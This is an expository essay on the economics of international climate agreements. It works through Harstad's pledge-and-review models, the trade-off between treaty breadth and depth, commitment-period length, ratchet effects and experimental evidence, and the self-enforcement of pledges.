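*Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) calculates how much a treaty must lower its ambition to attract more members. In its model, treaty members can count only a fraction of the damage that their emissions do to the group. If they count all of it and benefits are quadratic, the stable group has three members. Outsiders to that group already do well, so a slightly weaker treaty does not attract them. They are better off joining only once the fraction falls to 0.65, when five countries take part. Similarly, in the table above, an outsider to the three-member agreement gains 6, the same as it would gain as a member of the five-member agreement.

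Finus also found that weakening an existing treaty differs from starting with a weak one. If an ambitious group already exists, outsiders will join a more modest scheme only if total emissions fall, in which case everyone gains. If no group exists yet, he could not rule out in general that countries would settle for a modest treaty that does worse than an ambitious one would have. The later paper *Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) concluded that modest targets can explain why some treaties have more members and achieve more than the standard theory predicts, although they never reach the best possible outcome.

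These earlier models do not explain why a group would stick to modest terms. Once five countries have joined, they could all gain by agreeing on a more ambitious package, and diplomats who meet face to face would probably notice this. But if countries foresee that the terms will rise after they join, fewer will join. Pledge-and-review offers an answer because members cannot trade one higher pledge for another, which reassures a hesitant country that joining will not commit it to much. This reassurance lasts only as long as members do not return to bargaining over a package.

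### When everyone is already in

Now suppose there are only five countries in the world. At *w* = 1, three of them join and gain 2 each, as before. At *w* = 1/2, all five join and gain 6 each. At *w* = 1/4, the limit rises to nine members, but there are still only five countries, which pledge only 1 each and gain 3.5 each. Once everyone has joined, Proposition 1 applies again, and a weaker procedure only weakens the pledges. The best weight in this example is the highest one at which all five countries still join.

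Some countries may take part whatever the terms. A member of the European Union, for instance, cannot easily opt out of an environmental agreement on its own. If four of the five countries are committed in this way, they can bargain with *w* = 1 and gain 4.5 each, but they would gain 6 each if they used *w* = 1/2 and the fifth country joined. If all five are committed, they gain 8 each with *w* = 1 and have no reason to weaken the procedure.

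Harstad's Proposition 3 generalises the comparison. Let *N* be the number of potential members and *C* the number of committed ones. If the alternative is the Nash bargaining solution with *w* = 1, everyone who would take part in the ambitious agreement prefers pledge-and-review when

min(*N* − 1, 2/*w*) / max(*C* − 1, 2) > √(0.5 / [*w*(1 − *w*/2)]).

The fraction on the left is the ratio between the numbers of partners a member has under the two procedures. The right-hand side is how many times larger the number of partners must be to make up for the lower weight. Weak pledges are therefore attractive when many countries can be won over and few will join anyway.

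Harstad uses this to explain the move from Kyoto to Paris. In the 1990s, many developing countries could not be expected to contribute much. Some have since become emerging economies whose emissions matter, which raises *N*. Seven of the countries that originally signed up to Kyoto, including Canada, Japan and Russia, decided not to take part in its second period, which lowers *C*.

A treaty can also create committed members artificially, by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it. If a treaty among five countries with *w* = 1 needs all five, each of them gets 8 by joining and nothing by refusing, so they all join. But the threat to abandon the treaty if one country refuses may not be credible, because the other four could each still gain 4.5 by going ahead without it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that a threat is credible only if the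 countries that have to carry it out would not jointly prefer to drop it, and this one fails that test. In any case, Harstad notes that Kyoto and Paris had the same threshold for taking effect, so the threshold cannot explain the difference between them.

### An illustration with 195 countries

As an illustration, Harstad calculates the weight *w* that would produce the Paris Agreement's membership. Setting 1 + 2/*w* equal to 195 gives *w* = 1/97. He then assumes *w* = 1 for Kyoto and finds that the committed countries would prefer pledge-and-review to the Kyoto procedure unless there were at least 29 of them.

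Under the formula for members' gains, countries gain more from the ambitious procedure than from pledge-and-review if at least 29 of them commit. Under pledge-and-review, 195 countries each pledge 2 and gain 386. Under the ambitious procedure, 28 committed countries would each pledge 27 and gain 364.5, while 29 would each gain 392. With 37, the number that had targets under Kyoto, each would gain 648. Harstad notes that the European Union had 28 members, but describes this as a coincidence.

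When 28 committed countries switch to pledge-and-review, total contributions fall from 756 to 390. The committed countries still benefit because each cuts its own costs from 364.5 to 2. The other 167 countries lose, since their gain drops from 756 to 386, and they would agree to the switch only if there were 20 committed countries or fewer. Harstad acknowledges this disagreement and says that the committed countries move to pledge-and-review too soon for global welfare. He uses the disagreement to explain why developing countries, which had no targets under Kyoto, wanted to continue with Kyoto. Proposition 3 is about which procedure the participants prefer, and they can prefer a treaty that achieves less for the climate.

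This is an illustration, not an estimate. The weight of 1/97 was not measured but derived from the membership that the theory is supposed to explain, so the fact that it yields 195 members is no evidence for the theory. It is also far below the benchmark of 1/2 that follows from independent, uniform shocks to the parties' patience, which would predict only five members. Reaching 195 requires assuming that governments are almost never close to indifferent about a delay, and the bargaining theory gives no independent reason to think so.

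### Members and effort

A country that does no more than the default is an outsider in the model but a party under the Paris Agreement, so the agreement's 195 members may include many that the theory would count as free riders. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, had earlier asked whether the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, each signed by about 150 countries, achieved full cooperation or merely wrote down what countries would have done without them.

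Harstad replies that empty pledges could explain the high participation in Paris but not why governments abandoned the Kyoto procedure. This is a fair objection, given that he wants one theory to explain several facts. However, Milkoreit's account, in which American domestic politics ruled out a stricter treaty, explains the change of procedure and is compatible with many of the pledges being empty. Universal membership may also be a sign that little was at stake, because in Barrett's 1998 model nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

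The pledge in the table stays constant only if costs rise with the square of effort. Harstad reports that as *w* falls, the pledge shrinks if costs rise faster than that and grows if they rise more slowly. The change can be small. For example, if costs rise with the cube of effort, the pledge falls by only about 9% as *w* goes from 1 towards zero, ignoring the rounding of members to whole numbers. In all these cases, a lower *w* still brings in more members and leaves each of them better off, provided that enough countries are left to join.

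Differences between countries matter more, because the model assumes that every new member adds as much as the last, while real emitters vary enormously in size. Nordhaus shows that when countries differ only in size, the carbon price without cooperation, as a fraction of the efficient price, equals the sum of the squares of their shares of world output. He estimates this fraction at about 12% for actual economies, the same as for a world of roughly eight equal countries. Breadth helps only when there are many potential members, so an effective number closer to eight than to 195 weakens the case for it. It also makes agreements among a few large emitters more interesting, and Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States may have been one.

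Starting with many parties may also make an agreement harder to strengthen later. Schmalensee, an economist, recommended in 1998 that climate policy start broad and become deep later. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system and its consensus rule, points out that a conflict between breadth and depth can develop as a regime admits more members, even if there was none at the start. Under a consensus rule, each new member is one more government that can block a stricter agreement.

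### Making membership worth more

Weak pledges attract members by requiring less of them. The alternative is to give members something that outsiders cannot have. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Each member may reach it with a tax, tradable permits or both. The club then charges a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-member countries.

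Members of an ordinary climate treaty can punish a free rider only by polluting more, which also hurts them. The tariff instead uses trade to make staying out costly, so members can keep cutting their own emissions. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff is enough to bring in most countries as long as the agreed carbon price is no higher than about $50 per ton. Without any penalty, the only stable groups in his model cut emissions very little.

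Suppose that all five countries in the example bargain with *w* = 1. Each gains 8 as a member, but a country that left would gain 12, because the other four would still pledge 3 each. A penalty worth slightly more than 4 makes leaving worse than staying. All five then stay in and each gain 8, compared with 6 under the best pledge-and-review outcome and 2 under the ambitious procedure without a penalty.

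Pledge-and-review had already brought nearly every country into the Paris Agreement, so a club could hardly add many more. In his 2018 summary, Harstad argues that the real benefit of giving club members exclusive advantages is that the group can adopt a more demanding procedure without losing many of them.

The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is the best real example of an agreement that deters free riders. It restricts trade between parties and non-parties, and nearly every country has joined. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol resembled it in several ways but had no such deterrent.

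The method might not carry over to climate policy. The penalty has to grow with the size of the group and its ambition. With ten countries and *w* = 1, a country that left would gain 72 and a member 40.5, so the penalty would have to exceed 31.5, which is over three quarters of what membership brings. Nordhaus says a successful club needs members to be able to exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves, and he presents his proposal as an idealised blueprint that will never exist in its pure form. Finus doubted that governments would use the method at all. Most of the cases he knew of where countries had linked an environmental agreement to another benefit involved only two countries, and he thought it would be hard to shut a country out of a trade agreement or a defence pact merely because it had not signed an environmental treaty.

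## How often to review, and whether reviews raise the standard

The commitment period in the Paris Agreement is five years. A short period lets the parties keep up with new technology, but it can discourage them from investing in that technology. Higher pledges after a review don't necessarily show that the review raised the standard, because pledges can rise for other reasons. A rule against weakening pledges can also lead parties to start with lower ones.

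### What a country does between reviews

In each period of Harstad's *Economic Journal* model, a country chooses its effort *q* and how much new clean-energy capacity *r* to build. Capacity *R* lasts forever, and new capacity comes into use one period after the country pays for it. The payoff in one period is

*a* × (everyone's effort) − *b*(*q* − *R*)²/2 − *cr*²/2

Here *a* is the value of a unit of effort to each country, *b* measures how steeply costs rise once effort exceeds capacity, and *c* measures how steeply the cost of building rises. The discount factor is *δ*, so a payoff one period later counts *δ* times as much.

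Let *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1 and *δ* equal 1/2. Without an agreement, a country's effort is one unit above its capacity, and it builds one unit of capacity per period, so its default effort rises over time. A pledge *x* adds the same amount of effort to this default in each of *T* periods. Countries pledge effort but not investment, because climate treaties leave the choice of technology to each government.

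Suppose two countries each have a weight of 1/2 on others, and reviews take place every three periods. Each country pledges 0.68. To meet the pledge more cheaply, it builds 0.27 units of extra capacity in the first period, 0.14 in the second and none in the third.

Capacity that a country pays for in the third period comes into use only after the review. Each extra unit of capacity raises the country's default by one unit. At the review, every country pledges a fixed amount above its default, so a country with an extra unit does one unit more in every later period, and its new pledge is no easier to meet. Half the benefit of that extra effort goes to the other country. This is the hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because it will lose part of the return in the next negotiation.

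If reviews take place every period, every period is the last before a review, so the agreement produces no extra investment. If reviews are far apart, countries invest more, but their pledges become outdated. In the three-period example, the cost of a further unit of effort, beyond what a country would bear for its own sake, is 0.68 in the first period, 0.41 in the second and 0.27 in the third. A country with a weight of 1/2 would raise its pledge until this cost reached 0.5. Because the cost is below 0.5 from the second period on, the country would then pledge more if it could pledge again.

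### The best length in an example

A member's gain from the agreement, added up over all future periods, is the product of two factors:

*α*²/[*β*(1 − *δ*<sup>T</sup>)] × (*n* − 1)²*w*(1 − *w*/2)

The benefit from another member's pledge, *α*, and the steepness of a member's own costs, *β*, now depend on *T*, because a longer period gives countries more time to build. The table lists the first factor, along with each country's pledge in the two-country example.

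| Periods between reviews (*T*) | *α* | *β* | First factor | Pledge when *w* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 2.78 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.40 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 2.90 | 0.70 |
| No further review | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

Reviewing every three periods is best. Reviewing every period gives the countries about two thirds of the best possible value, while never reviewing gives them 96%. But the second figure is high mainly because the countries in this example care so little about the future. If *δ* is 0.9, reviewing every three periods is still best, but never reviewing gives 38% of the best value, and reviewing every period gives 6%.

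With annual discounting of about 5%, a period in this example lasts about 14 years if *δ* is 1/2 and about two years if *δ* is 0.9. The example shows why the best length lies between the extremes, but a government can't use it to determine whether five years is right.

### Why a weaker procedure needs no different timetable

The weight on others, *w*, appears only in the second factor, and the commitment period, *T*, appears only in the first, so the same *T* gives the largest gain whatever *w* is. If *w* is halved, a country pledges half as much and builds half the extra capacity, so the losses from reviewing too often and too seldom shrink in the same proportion. Harstad's Proposition 4 shows that the result still holds when *w* also determines how many countries join.

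Harstad uses this to explain why Kyoto's first commitment period and the Paris cycle are both five years long, despite the treaties' many other differences. This is weak evidence for the theory. Kyoto's second period lasted eight years, which he attributes to the wish to avoid a gap before the Paris pledges took effect. Some of the first Paris pledges ran to 2025 and others to 2030, so governments bound themselves for different lengths of time. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) says that two global climate agreements are too few to learn much from without theory.

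### When the best length changes

The hold-up problem arises because governments decide how much to build. If competing private firms decide instead, they compare the cost of new capacity with what it will earn them and ignore the effect on their country's position at the next review. Parties should then review every period. In the example, the first factor rises to 4.00, compared with 2.95 for the best timetable when governments invest. However, governments tax and subsidise clean energy, and Harstad notes that they could use these powers to bring investment back to the level they prefer, which would restore the hold-up problem.

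Countries can get the same 4.00 by pledging a rising path in advance, with no further reviews. With two countries and a weight of 1/2, each would pledge 0.5 above its original default in the first period, 1 in the second, 1.5 in the third and so on. As long as the parties can foresee costs, this avoids the choice between outdated targets and hold-up that a fixed pledge forces. The pledges rise with capacity, and no country holds back investment, because no future negotiation can take away the return.

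The form of the pledge matters too. If countries pledge a carbon tax or a rate of investment, commitment periods of any length work equally well, because the best tax or investment rate stays constant over time. Some of the first Paris pledges partly took such a form. India, for instance, promised that non-fossil sources would make up about 40% of its installed generating capacity by 2030. But either pledge on its own gives only 2.00 in the example, because a tax pledge doesn't induce extra investment and an investment pledge doesn't induce extra effort beyond capacity.

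Uncertainty is a reason to shorten the time between reviews. Harstad's 2024 chapter draws on a 1987 model by Harris and Holmström, in which the parties to a contract weigh the cost of rewriting it against the growing risk that its terms no longer fit. Greater uncertainty about the future makes a shorter-lasting contract better. In climate agreements, governments would want stricter targets if technology turned out better than expected or damage turned out worse. Nobody knows what emissions should be several decades from now, so even a preset path needs an occasional review.

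Membership can also matter, despite Proposition 4. The chapter describes a model in which members choose how long the agreement will last after they see who has joined. If many countries have joined, they choose a long agreement. If some have stayed out, they may prefer a short one, in the hope that more will join next time. A short agreement creates the hold-up problem, which makes staying out less attractive and so helps sustain a larger group.

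Short agreements can even be worse than none if each further ton of emissions does more harm than the last. A country that expects a negotiation to limit emissions then expects a further ton to do less harm, so it has less reason to build clean capacity. Investment can fall below its default level, and the loss can exceed the gain from the emissions cuts. This cannot happen in the example above, where every ton does the same harm and hold-up only reduces investment to the default. Harstad finds that short agreements are most likely to be worse than none when capacity is expensive and long-lasting and many countries take part. The countries would then do better to promise in advance not to negotiate, but that promise is hard to keep because they all gain from negotiating once they have invested.

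One remedy is to make pledges early enough for countries to build capacity before the pledges apply. A strict pledge then encourages investment, and the chapter concludes that shorter agreements should be stricter. In the table, however, the shortest agreements have the weakest pledges, because its one-period pledges apply before any new capacity is ready.

The theory therefore supports frequent reviews when technology is hard to predict and private firms decide what to build, and longer periods between reviews when governments do most of the investing and can roughly predict how technology will develop.

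### What rises from round to round

The next table continues the two-country example with reviews every three periods. It shows one country's effort in the first period of each round, starting with no capacity.

| Round | Effort without an agreement | Effort with the agreement | Difference | Pledge above the current default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.09 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
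| 3 | 7.00 | 8.49 | 1.49 | 0.68 |

Most of the rise in effort from 1.68 to 8.49 would have happened without an agreement. The rest comes from the extra capacity the country built to meet earlier pledges, which adds 0.41 in each round to its default, the effort it would make anyway. The pledge never becomes more demanding relative to the default at that point, so the rise in effort doesn't show that reviews raise the standard.

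Pressure from reviews has no effect in Harstad's model because he assumes that countries respond to current capacity and not to how anyone behaved earlier. A review therefore cannot shame a laggard or reward a leader. The amount pledged above the default changes only if something else does, such as the cost of clean energy, the number of members or the weight given to other countries. We cannot tell from the model whether reviews put useful pressure on governments, but it shows that rising pledges do not prove that they do.

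The agreement still has some lasting benefit. If it ended after the first round, the country would keep using its extra capacity, and its effort would stay 0.41 above its level without an agreement.

### Small steps that cannot be undone

Pledges might also rise because the parties are wary of each other and prefer to start small. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who suggested in 1960 that parties can build cooperation through small steps, each depending on the last. They cite Marx and Matthews (2000) and Lockwood and Thomas (2002), among others, for the theoretical result that more frequent interaction can increase contributions to a public good, especially if nobody can take a contribution back.

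A variant of the two-country example shows how this can work. It leaves out investment, and country A gains *x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>²/2 per period, where *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the two countries' extra efforts. Country B's gain is symmetric. Neither country can ever reduce its effort, and *δ* is 0.9. If the plan is for both to jump straight to an effort of 0.9, neither will do so, because a country that keeps to the plan gains 0.495 per period, while one that does nothing gains 0.9 per period from the other's irreversible effort.

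But the two countries can both raise their effort a little in each period, on the understanding that if either fails to take the next step, neither will take any more. A country that stops saves the cost of its own further steps but loses the benefit of all those the other would have taken. If they start from zero and raise effort as fast as they can while keeping each step just worth taking, their effort levels are 0.45, 0.56, 0.63, 0.67 and so on. These levels approach 0.9 but never reach it, so they stay below the efficient level of 1.

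This explains how effort can rise even though costs and technology haven't changed. The rule against reducing effort protects past progress, but it also weakens the punishment for free riding, so the countries have to start low. If they could reduce their effort, each could threaten to return to the default when the other fell short, and with *δ* at 0.9 that threat would be enough to support the efficient effort from the first period. Under the rule, a country can respond to a shortfall only by refusing to do more.

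### Learning about costs

Governments also learn between reviews. If clean energy turns out cheaper than they expected, they can pledge more at the next review. But the Paris ratchet gives them little room to lower a target that proves more expensive than they thought.

Suppose a country pledges as if each unit of effort were worth 0.5 to it, and *x* units of effort cost *x*²/2. It pledges 0.5. By the next review, the cost is equally likely to have halved or risen by half. If the country can revise its pledge freely, it will pledge 1 if the cost has halved and 0.33 if it has risen. If it can't go below its first pledge, it risks being stuck with a pledge that is too high when the cost rises. Weighting both rounds equally, it therefore starts at 0.43 instead of 0.5.

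| | First pledge | Average second pledge | Average over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to revise | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Weaker pledges forbidden | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

With the ratchet, pledges rise faster but overall effort is slightly lower. Part of the rise makes up for the country's cautious start, so how fast pledges rise is a poor measure of how well a ratchet works.

### How good performance raises the bar

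Economists had studied a similar problem inside firms and planned economies long before the Paris Agreement. Suppose a worker can finish in six hours a task that the manager thinks takes eight. If the worker does it in six, the manager will expect six from then on, so the worker slows down. This is called the ratchet effect, and it arises because the manager cannot promise to ignore what the worker's performance reveals. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, credit the first formal models to Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole in 1985 and to Laffont and Tirole a few years later.

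In both hold-up and the ratchet effect, a party expects to be penalized later for doing well now. A party facing hold-up builds too little new capacity, while one facing the ratchet effect hides capacity it already has.

The effect also occurs in practice. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) describes a study by Amano and Ohashi of the Japanese television market. The rules required televisions sold in a target year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best product sold in an earlier base year. Manufacturers responded by holding back on efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient models.

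Under the Paris Agreement, each government sets its own next pledge and has no manager to raise it, but it can still face the same incentive. A country that easily beats its target shows that the target was easy, and other governments or its own voters may then demand more. A government that expects this has reason to promise little and beat the promise only slightly.

Ekmekci and colleagues show that dealing with many parties at once can reduce the problem. In their model, a manager can commit to a contract for only one period at a time, but all workers see if she breaks a promise to one of them. If she does, workers who have not yet revealed how productive they are will refuse to reveal it. She therefore has reason to treat productive workers well after they reveal themselves, as long as she still expects to learn from the others. In the best arrangement, workers come forward gradually.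 Each is rewarded for several periods, and then the reward shrinks until the manager takes the whole surplus.

A climate treaty could use part of this approach. If governments did not immediately demand more of the first country to beat its target, others might be less afraid to follow. But the manager in the model pays the workers and profits from what they reveal. The Paris Agreement gives nobody the task of paying early leaders, and other governments gain directly from asking those leaders for more.

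### Ratchet rules in the laboratory

Gallier and Sturm tested whether a ratchet makes people start low. Participants received money each period and divided it between themselves and a public good. One group could contribute any amount each time. Members of a second group could not contribute less than they had in the previous period, and members of a third had to contribute more each time. The cost of contributing rose with the amount, so even a selfish player would contribute something.

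Participants under both ratchets started well below the group without one. Their contributions then rose, but too slowly to make up the difference, so their total contributions were lower. Selfish players should give the same total under all three rules. The rule against lower contributions shouldn't affect them, because their best plan is to give the same amount in every period, which the rule allows. Gallier and Sturm, who published the study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* in 2021, attribute the low start to fear of free riders, since someone who gives generously under a ratchet cannot cut back if the rest of the group gives little.

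The 2024 experiment by Gallier and colleagues, since published in the same journal, also varied how often people decide. Its 368 participants, recruited through the University of Cologne's laboratory, played online in fixed groups of four for five rounds. Each player received 100 units of experimental money per round. Every unit contributed to the public good returned 0.5 to each of the four members, so the giver lost a net 0.5 and the group received 2 in total. Some players made one decision per round, while others made five, adding to their contribution each time. Half of the groups in each condition had a ratchet, which required every player to contribute at least as much as in the previous round.

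| Average contribution | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 46.4 | 40.5 | 33.4 | 26.2 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.1 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 67.8 | 62.1 | 59.2 | 56.4 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

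With one decision per round, the ratchet cut first-round contributions by more than half. By the last round, players with the ratchet were giving three times as much as those without it. Over the whole game, players without the ratchet gave slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a decrease in average contributions of about 12 units to an increase of about 6, so they rule out a large benefit from the ratchet but not a modest one.

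After five rounds, players with the ratchet had given only 14 units less in total than those without it, and they gave 24 more in the last round alone. If both groups had continued at their last-round levels, the ratchet group's total would have been higher after a sixth round. A longer game might still not have favoured the ratchet, because contributions in such games often collapse when players know the end is near, and people who face more rounds under a ratchet might start even lower. But a climate treaty is meant to last for many rounds, and five may be too few to judge a rule that lowers contributions at first.

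Gallier and colleagues attribute the low start to conditional cooperators, people who give if others do. In the groups with one decision per round and no ratchet, players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by about 17 units on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only about 6, so contributions fell over time. A ratchet prevents this fall, but generous players know they can't cut back later, so they start by giving less. Before the experiment, the researchers simulated groups that were half conditional cooperators and half people who never give. In these simulations, the ratchet broke even if it reduced first-round contributions to 41% of the usual level. In the experiment, they fell to 45%.

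Players contributed nearly twice as much when they decided five times per round instead of once, with or without the ratchet. Without the ratchet, they gave about 18 units in the first of the five decisions, compared with 46 from players who had only one. They could see what others in their group had given before adding more. Each step exposed them to little risk, and contributions within a group stayed much closer together.

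The result is a good argument for letting governments add to their pledges in small steps while they watch one another, which Article 4.11 of the Paris Agreement already allows. Gallier and colleagues also take it as support for more frequent rounds of climate pledges, but it doesn't show that every pledge should expire sooner. Players who decided five times spent the same 100 units in smaller portions, and they could not withdraw a portion during the round. This is closer to Schelling's small steps than to a shorter commitment period. The players also had nothing to invest in, so the hold-up problem could not arise.

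A ban on lowering pledges seems to help within a period but to cause caution when it carries over into later ones. This would explain why two older experiments, which Gallier and Sturm describe, differ from the findings on ratchets. Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001) let participants update their pledges continuously until a period ended, when the latest pledge became the contribution. People contributed more if they could only raise their pledges than if they could also lower them. A generous pledge reassured the others, who could respond within moments. If they did not, the giver could start again at zero in the next period, because pledges did not carry over.

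A standard can also rise without depending on a party's own record. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2020), which Gallier and Sturm also describe, each member of a group had to contribute a required amount, and everyone earned a bonus if all of them did. Groups did especially well when the requirement started low and increased gradually. Their task was easier than cutting emissions, because nobody could profit by letting the others contribute. But fixing the requirement in advance removes one cause of the ratchet effect, since a participant who gives little now does not get an easier target later. Harstad's preset path has the same advantage. A government could set such a path within pledge-and-review by announcing a schedule of rising targets at the start, although it would have to estimate its costs many years ahead.

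## When a pledge is kept without an outside enforcer

The results so far on bargaining, membership and timing assume that an accepted pledge binds a party for *T* periods. But governments can break their pledges, so Harstad also works out when keeping a pledge is in a party's own interest. An agreement is self-enforcing if every party would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating.

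### Cheating once and losing the rest

The simplest case is the two-country example without investment and with a review every period. Each country puts a weight of 1/2 on others, so each pledges 0.5 and gains 0.375 per period. Suppose that if either falls short, both return to the default for good. A country that cheats still receives the other's effort for one period and saves its own cost of 0.125, but it loses 0.375 in every later period. If the discount factor *δ* is 1/2, the present value of those losses is 0.375, three times the saving, so the country keeps its pledge.

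If the weight is 1, each country pledges 1. Cheating then saves a country 0.5 but loses it future gains worth 0.5, so it is indifferent. Compared with a pledge of 0.5, the saving is four times as large, but the future gains are only a third larger. Harstad shows in his 2024 chapter that pledges hold in this simple case if *w* ≤ 2*δ*.

In the full model countries also invest, and a cheater profits from what the others build. Proposition 5 says that pledges are self-enforcing if and only if

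*w* ≤ *ŵ* = 2 − 2(1 − *δs*) × *a*(1 − *δ*<sup>T</sup>)/[*α*(1 − *δ*)]

Here *s* is the share of its pledge that a country has not yet covered with extra capacity in the second period. In the earlier example, *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1, *δ* is 1/2 and reviews take place every three periods. *α* is 1.90, and the uncovered part of the pledge falls from 0.68 to 0.41, so *s* is 0.6. The limit is 2 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.875/0.95, or about 0.71.

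| | Pledge-and-review (*w* = 1/2) | Nash bargaining solution (*w* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's pledge | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| Value of keeping it | 1.11 | 1.47 |
| Value of cheating at once | 0.95 | 1.90 |

With a weight of 1/2, a cheater gets 0.68 units of effort from the other country in the current period. The other country also builds 0.27 units of capacity before it learns of the cheating. It keeps using that capacity, so its default is 0.27 higher in every later period, which is worth another 0.27 to the cheater. Cheating is most tempting in the first period of each commitment because countries build most then.

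Longer commitments are harder to enforce in this example. The formula gives a limit of 1.00 with a review every period, 0.80 with one every two periods, 0.71 with one every three, and 0.59 with no further reviews. A long commitment encourages the others to build early, which leaves more behind for a cheater. The earlier calculation of the best length assumed that everyone complies, so it did not account for this advantage of shorter commitments.

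The number of parties has no effect on the limit. In a five-member agreement with *w* = 1/2 and no investment, each member pledges 2, so a member that cheats saves 2 and then loses 6 in every later period, the same one-to-three ratio as for two countries. Each new member raises everyone's pledge, so the burden and the benefit both grow with the square of the number of partners. If the size of the pledge were fixed, a larger group would make it easier to sustain. With *δ* at 1/2, two countries can sustain a pledge of at most 1 each, while five can sustain up to 4 each.

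Patience matters much more. If *δ* is 0.9, the limit in the three-period example rises to about 1.60, and even the Nash bargaining outcome holds. A period is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. At the earlier discount rate of 5% a year, a period lasts about two years when *δ* is 0.9 and 14 years when it is 1/2. Ambitious pledges therefore fail the test only if governments are very impatient, slow to respond or unwilling to punish for long.

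Parties that bargain over a package could also foresee the problem and ask less of one another. In the three-period example, the largest pledge the countries would keep is 0.96. If both pledged that much, each would gain 1.35, compared with 1.11 under pledge-and-review. The fact that modest pledges are easier to keep is therefore not by itself a reason to choose a procedure that produces them.

### What the threat requires

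The threat of losing future cooperation works only if the parties always expect another round. Suppose they know that the agreement ends after round 10. In round 10 nobody has later cooperation to lose, so everyone cheats. Everyone then cheats in round 9 too, because they know cooperation will collapse in round 10 whatever they do. The same reasoning applies to round 8 and so on, back to the first. Harstad offers this as a reason the Paris Agreement calls for new pledges every five years and sets no final round.

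An uncertain ending does less damage than a known one. If the agreement has a one in three chance of ending after each period, a country with a *δ* of 0.9 behaves as if its *δ* were 0.6. In the simple case, the limit falls from 1.8 to 1.2, and countries still keep pledges of any weight up to 1.

Someone must also notice the cheating. Since every country returns to the default, the others do not need to know who cheated, only that total pollution is higher than agreed. But they may miss it, and they may resume cooperation after a while. The 2024 chapter adds both possibilities to the simple case. If the others detect cheating with probability *q* and then stop cooperating for *L* periods, the condition becomes

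*w* ≤ 2*qD*/(1 + *qD*), where *D* = *δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*<sup>L</sup>

*D* is the length of the punishment with later periods discounted. With *δ* at 1/2, the limits are as follows.

| Chance of detection | Punishment lasts 1 period | 2 periods | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Pledges with a weight of 1/2 are kept under a short punishment if detection is certain. If the chance of detection is 50%, they are kept when the punishment lasts at least two periods, but not when it lasts only one. Vague pledges are therefore hard to enforce as well as to compare, because nobody can tell whether a government fell short of an unclear promise.

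The hardest requirement is that the other countries carry out the threat. After one country cheats, all of them, including the cheater, would be better off forgiving it and continuing the agreement. If the cheater expects forgiveness, both *L* and the limit are close to zero. Harstad acknowledges that pledges are harder to sustain if parties can renegotiate the punishment, and that punishments harsher than a return to the default would sustain more.

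A large membership makes forgiveness more tempting, though it does not change the formula. In the illustration with 195 countries, each pledged 2 and gained 386. If one stopped contributing, each of the others would lose 2 per period. Each would give up the remaining 384 by carrying out the threat. The other 194 governments are unlikely to abandon a treaty because one small country missed its target.

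Harstad's two arguments are also in tension. In his bargaining theory, he set aside strategies that punish a party for its past pledges, partly because parties may prefer to renegotiate, but he relies on the same kind of punishment to show that parties keep their pledges. The objection about renegotiation applies to both arguments, although one could defend the difference by saying that a broken pledge is easier to recognise than an unambitious one, and so makes a better trigger for punishment.

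### Raising the cost of cheating

If pledges are too ambitious to be self-enforcing, the parties can add a penalty for breaking them. In the three-period example with *w* = 1, cheating is worth 1.90 and compliance 1.47, so a penalty worth more than 0.43 at the time of cheating would be enough to deter it. With *w* = 1/2, the parties would need no penalty.

Harstad uses this to explain why Kyoto's targets were legally binding and the Paris pledges are not. No court can force a government to cut emissions, but he quotes the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, as saying that violating a more binding commitment has more serious consequences. Such a commitment signals that a government is serious, so breaking it does more harm to the government's credibility in later negotiations and may bring sanctions at home and abroad. But a government only partly controls its country's emissions and could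 violate a binding target by accident, so parties that would keep their pledges anyway prefer them not to be legally binding.

In support, Harstad cites Bodansky and Rajamani's finding that all 36 parties that stayed in Kyoto after Canada left met their targets for the first period. Canada's exclusion matters because, by leaving, it avoided many of the consequences of missing a legally binding target. Milkoreit attributes the looser procedure to American domestic politics, which could also account for the looser legal form.

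Reputation can hold governments to pledges the law doesn't cover if breaking one promise makes it harder for them to make others. Downs and Jones observed in 2002 that a growing number of scholars regarded reputation as the main reason states keep treaties. It works best when future partners can tell a deliberate breach from bad luck. The evidence on whether public criticism changes what governments do comes from experiments and the record of climate agreements.

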